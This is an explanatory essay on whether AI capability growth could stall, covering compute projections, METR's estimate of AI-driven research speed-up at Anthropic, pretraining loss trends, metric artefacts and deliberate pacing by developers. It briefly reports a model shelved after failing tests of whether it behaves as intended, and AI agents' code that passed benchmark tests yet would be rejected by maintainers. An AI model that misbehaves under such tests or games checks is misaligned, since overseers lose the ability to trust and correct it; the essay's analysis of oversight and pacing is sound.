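The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which the press reported in September 2025 and which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before growth in compute slows. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

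These are long delays, but they are not plateaus. Even if compute stopped growing, researchers could run the same number of experiments every year and keep finding improvements, but at a declining rate.

### What AI researchers could change

One objection is that AI now does much of the work of AI research. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that only experimental compute limits progress in algorithms, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI labour speeds up AI progress.

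METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence against that assumption. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. They measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so the constant in the compute model must have changed.

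Doubling the pace of overall progress takes far more than double the research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps its old pace, algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding algorithms, tripling that pace without more experiments takes $3^2$, or nine, times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling progress took four to nine times as much labour at the start of the acceleration and takes perhaps ten times as much now, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

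The same arithmetic supports the reply that experiments still need compute, since ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. Whitfill and colleagues also ran a version of their model that included human researchers. They used estimates for OpenAI, in which labour counts for two-thirds of research input and staff grow 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent. Effective labour would then have to grow more than eightfold a year to cancel a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year. AI may have provided one such increase in labour at Anthropic, but it would have to provide another every year.

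Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without more compute, but does not test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at scales that nobody can yet afford to try. METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would arise in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

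Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The published evidence is less clear-cut. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9.

Another, less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If this explanation is right, proportionality could still hold with a higher constant, and a compute slowdown would slow progress as much as Whitfill and colleagues expect, but from a faster starting pace.

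Slower growth in compute would probably slow progress in AI capabilities, though somewhat less than proportionally. It seems unlikely to cause a complete stall on its own before 2030.

### Earlier forecasts of a plateau

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that larger neural networks would not become reliable or truly understand language, and that researchers needed to combine them with older methods based on explicit symbols. His forecast is hard to score because he named no metric or date. He was right that errors and invented facts would persist for years, but the stall did not happen. GPT-4 appeared a year after the essay and did far better than its predecessor on most tests.

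In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, had levelled off. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at up to 30 times the price of the older GPT-4o, and many reviewers found the improvement too small for the money.

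OpenAI has since published figures that largely confirm those reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Someone who concluded in 2024 that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled was right, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI had stalled, because pretraining is only one of its component technologies.

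The successor was already on sale, as OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability metrics and checked how well each curve predicted later data. It found that progress had sped up on three of the metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

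The fourth metric, an index based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not trained their models for those conditions. The index also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

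### The fall in pretraining loss

The figures that confirmed the pretraining stall also show a sharp recovery. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next piece of text, so lower is better. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91. OpenAI's models produced a run of new results in mathematics when their loss was near 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

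*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend.

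In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks most of this is a one-time catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first model after the break in similar terms.

The two readings give different forecasts. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. Over the whole four years it fell by an average of 0.047 a year, twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. If 2026 was a catch-up, the fall should soon slow to about that average. If AI is now speeding up pretraining research, loss should keep falling by 0.156 a year or more. After a year the two forecasts would differ by about 0.11, four times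 the gap between GPT-4.5 and its neighbours, so the models of 2027 should show which forecast is closer.

Anthropic's data somewhat favour the catch-up reading. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, includes the company's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Catch-up would explain this difference, because a company that had not fallen behind had less to catch up on. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

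The sharp bend could also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how newer models split text. He doubts that measurement explains the whole bend.

### How a metric can create or hide a stall

Loss and capability have diverged twice, in opposite directions. The table lists OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

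| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Loss does not measure that gain, so an analyst who tracked loss would have seen a stall. GPT-4.5 had the best loss in the table and beat GPT-4o by ten points, so the larger pretraining run had worked. The model disappointed people because o1 was already better.

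In 2026 the pattern reversed. Loss fell much faster, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index showed no matching break in trend. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends both on its pretraining and on how well it uses a long written answer, and the two have improved at different times. Models can write as much as they need on both indices, so better reasoning raised scores while pretraining was flat. This is a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note, but it fits the table.

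Loss is also a bounded metric. It has a floor above zero because no model can predict which of two equally good names a programmer will choose for a variable. Nobody knows where that floor is. Loss could flatten because little predictable structure remains in the test text, even if models keep gaining abilities that people care about.

Time horizon has a different problem, which is that its growth can seem to slow even when models are improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

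Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters less for detecting a stall. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A constant error does not change the growth rate, so it cannot create or hide a stall. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

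### The tasks AI cannot do yet

Capabilities can keep rising while their effect on the economy levels off. Economists call the tasks that hold back a whole job its weak links, and they limit it in the same way that installation labour limits the price of a solar roof. Suppose AI speeds up 90 per cent of a job and a person still does the rest at the old pace:

| AI's speed on its share of the job | Speed of the whole job |
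|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |

A hundredfold improvement in AI, from the first row to the last, less than doubles the output. A chart of finished work would be almost flat even though AI's speed had not stalled.

Weak judgement is likely to limit AI capabilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, according to a March 2026 item in METR's *Notes*.

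Research also has weak links, which could slow AI capabilities themselves. If choosing what to study takes 5 per cent of a researcher's time and AI cannot help with it, AI can make that researcher at most 20 times as productive. Anthropic's staff may already be more than 10 times as productive as they would be without AI. But weak links can disappear suddenly. If AI learned to do the last tenth of the job in the table as fast as the rest, output would jump from 9.9 times the old level to 1,000 times, and this would be hard to predict from earlier output figures.

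### Slowing down on purpose

AI developers can also slow progress over safety concerns. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public trend hardly paused.

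Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

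Three of the group's members, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how progress can catch up after a pause by drawing on what they call an overhang of unused progress. While a large training run waits, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the company can use all of them when the run starts. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 15 per cent more out of the same compute.

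A limit would have a larger effect if several companies accepted it for longer. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even a simple version but think other versions would work better, because under a simple one companies could continue reinforcement learning and save better algorithms for later. Kaplan objects that such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He also objects that companies could alter their loss figures through choices in training and testing.

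If companies adopted such a limit, loss would flatten at the agreed value while other capability metrics might keep rising. The cause would be easier to identify than that of almost any other stall, because the companies would have to announce the limit in advance, though an analyst with only the chart could mistake the plateau for a technical ceiling. How long the stall lasted would depend on whether the companies kept to the limit.
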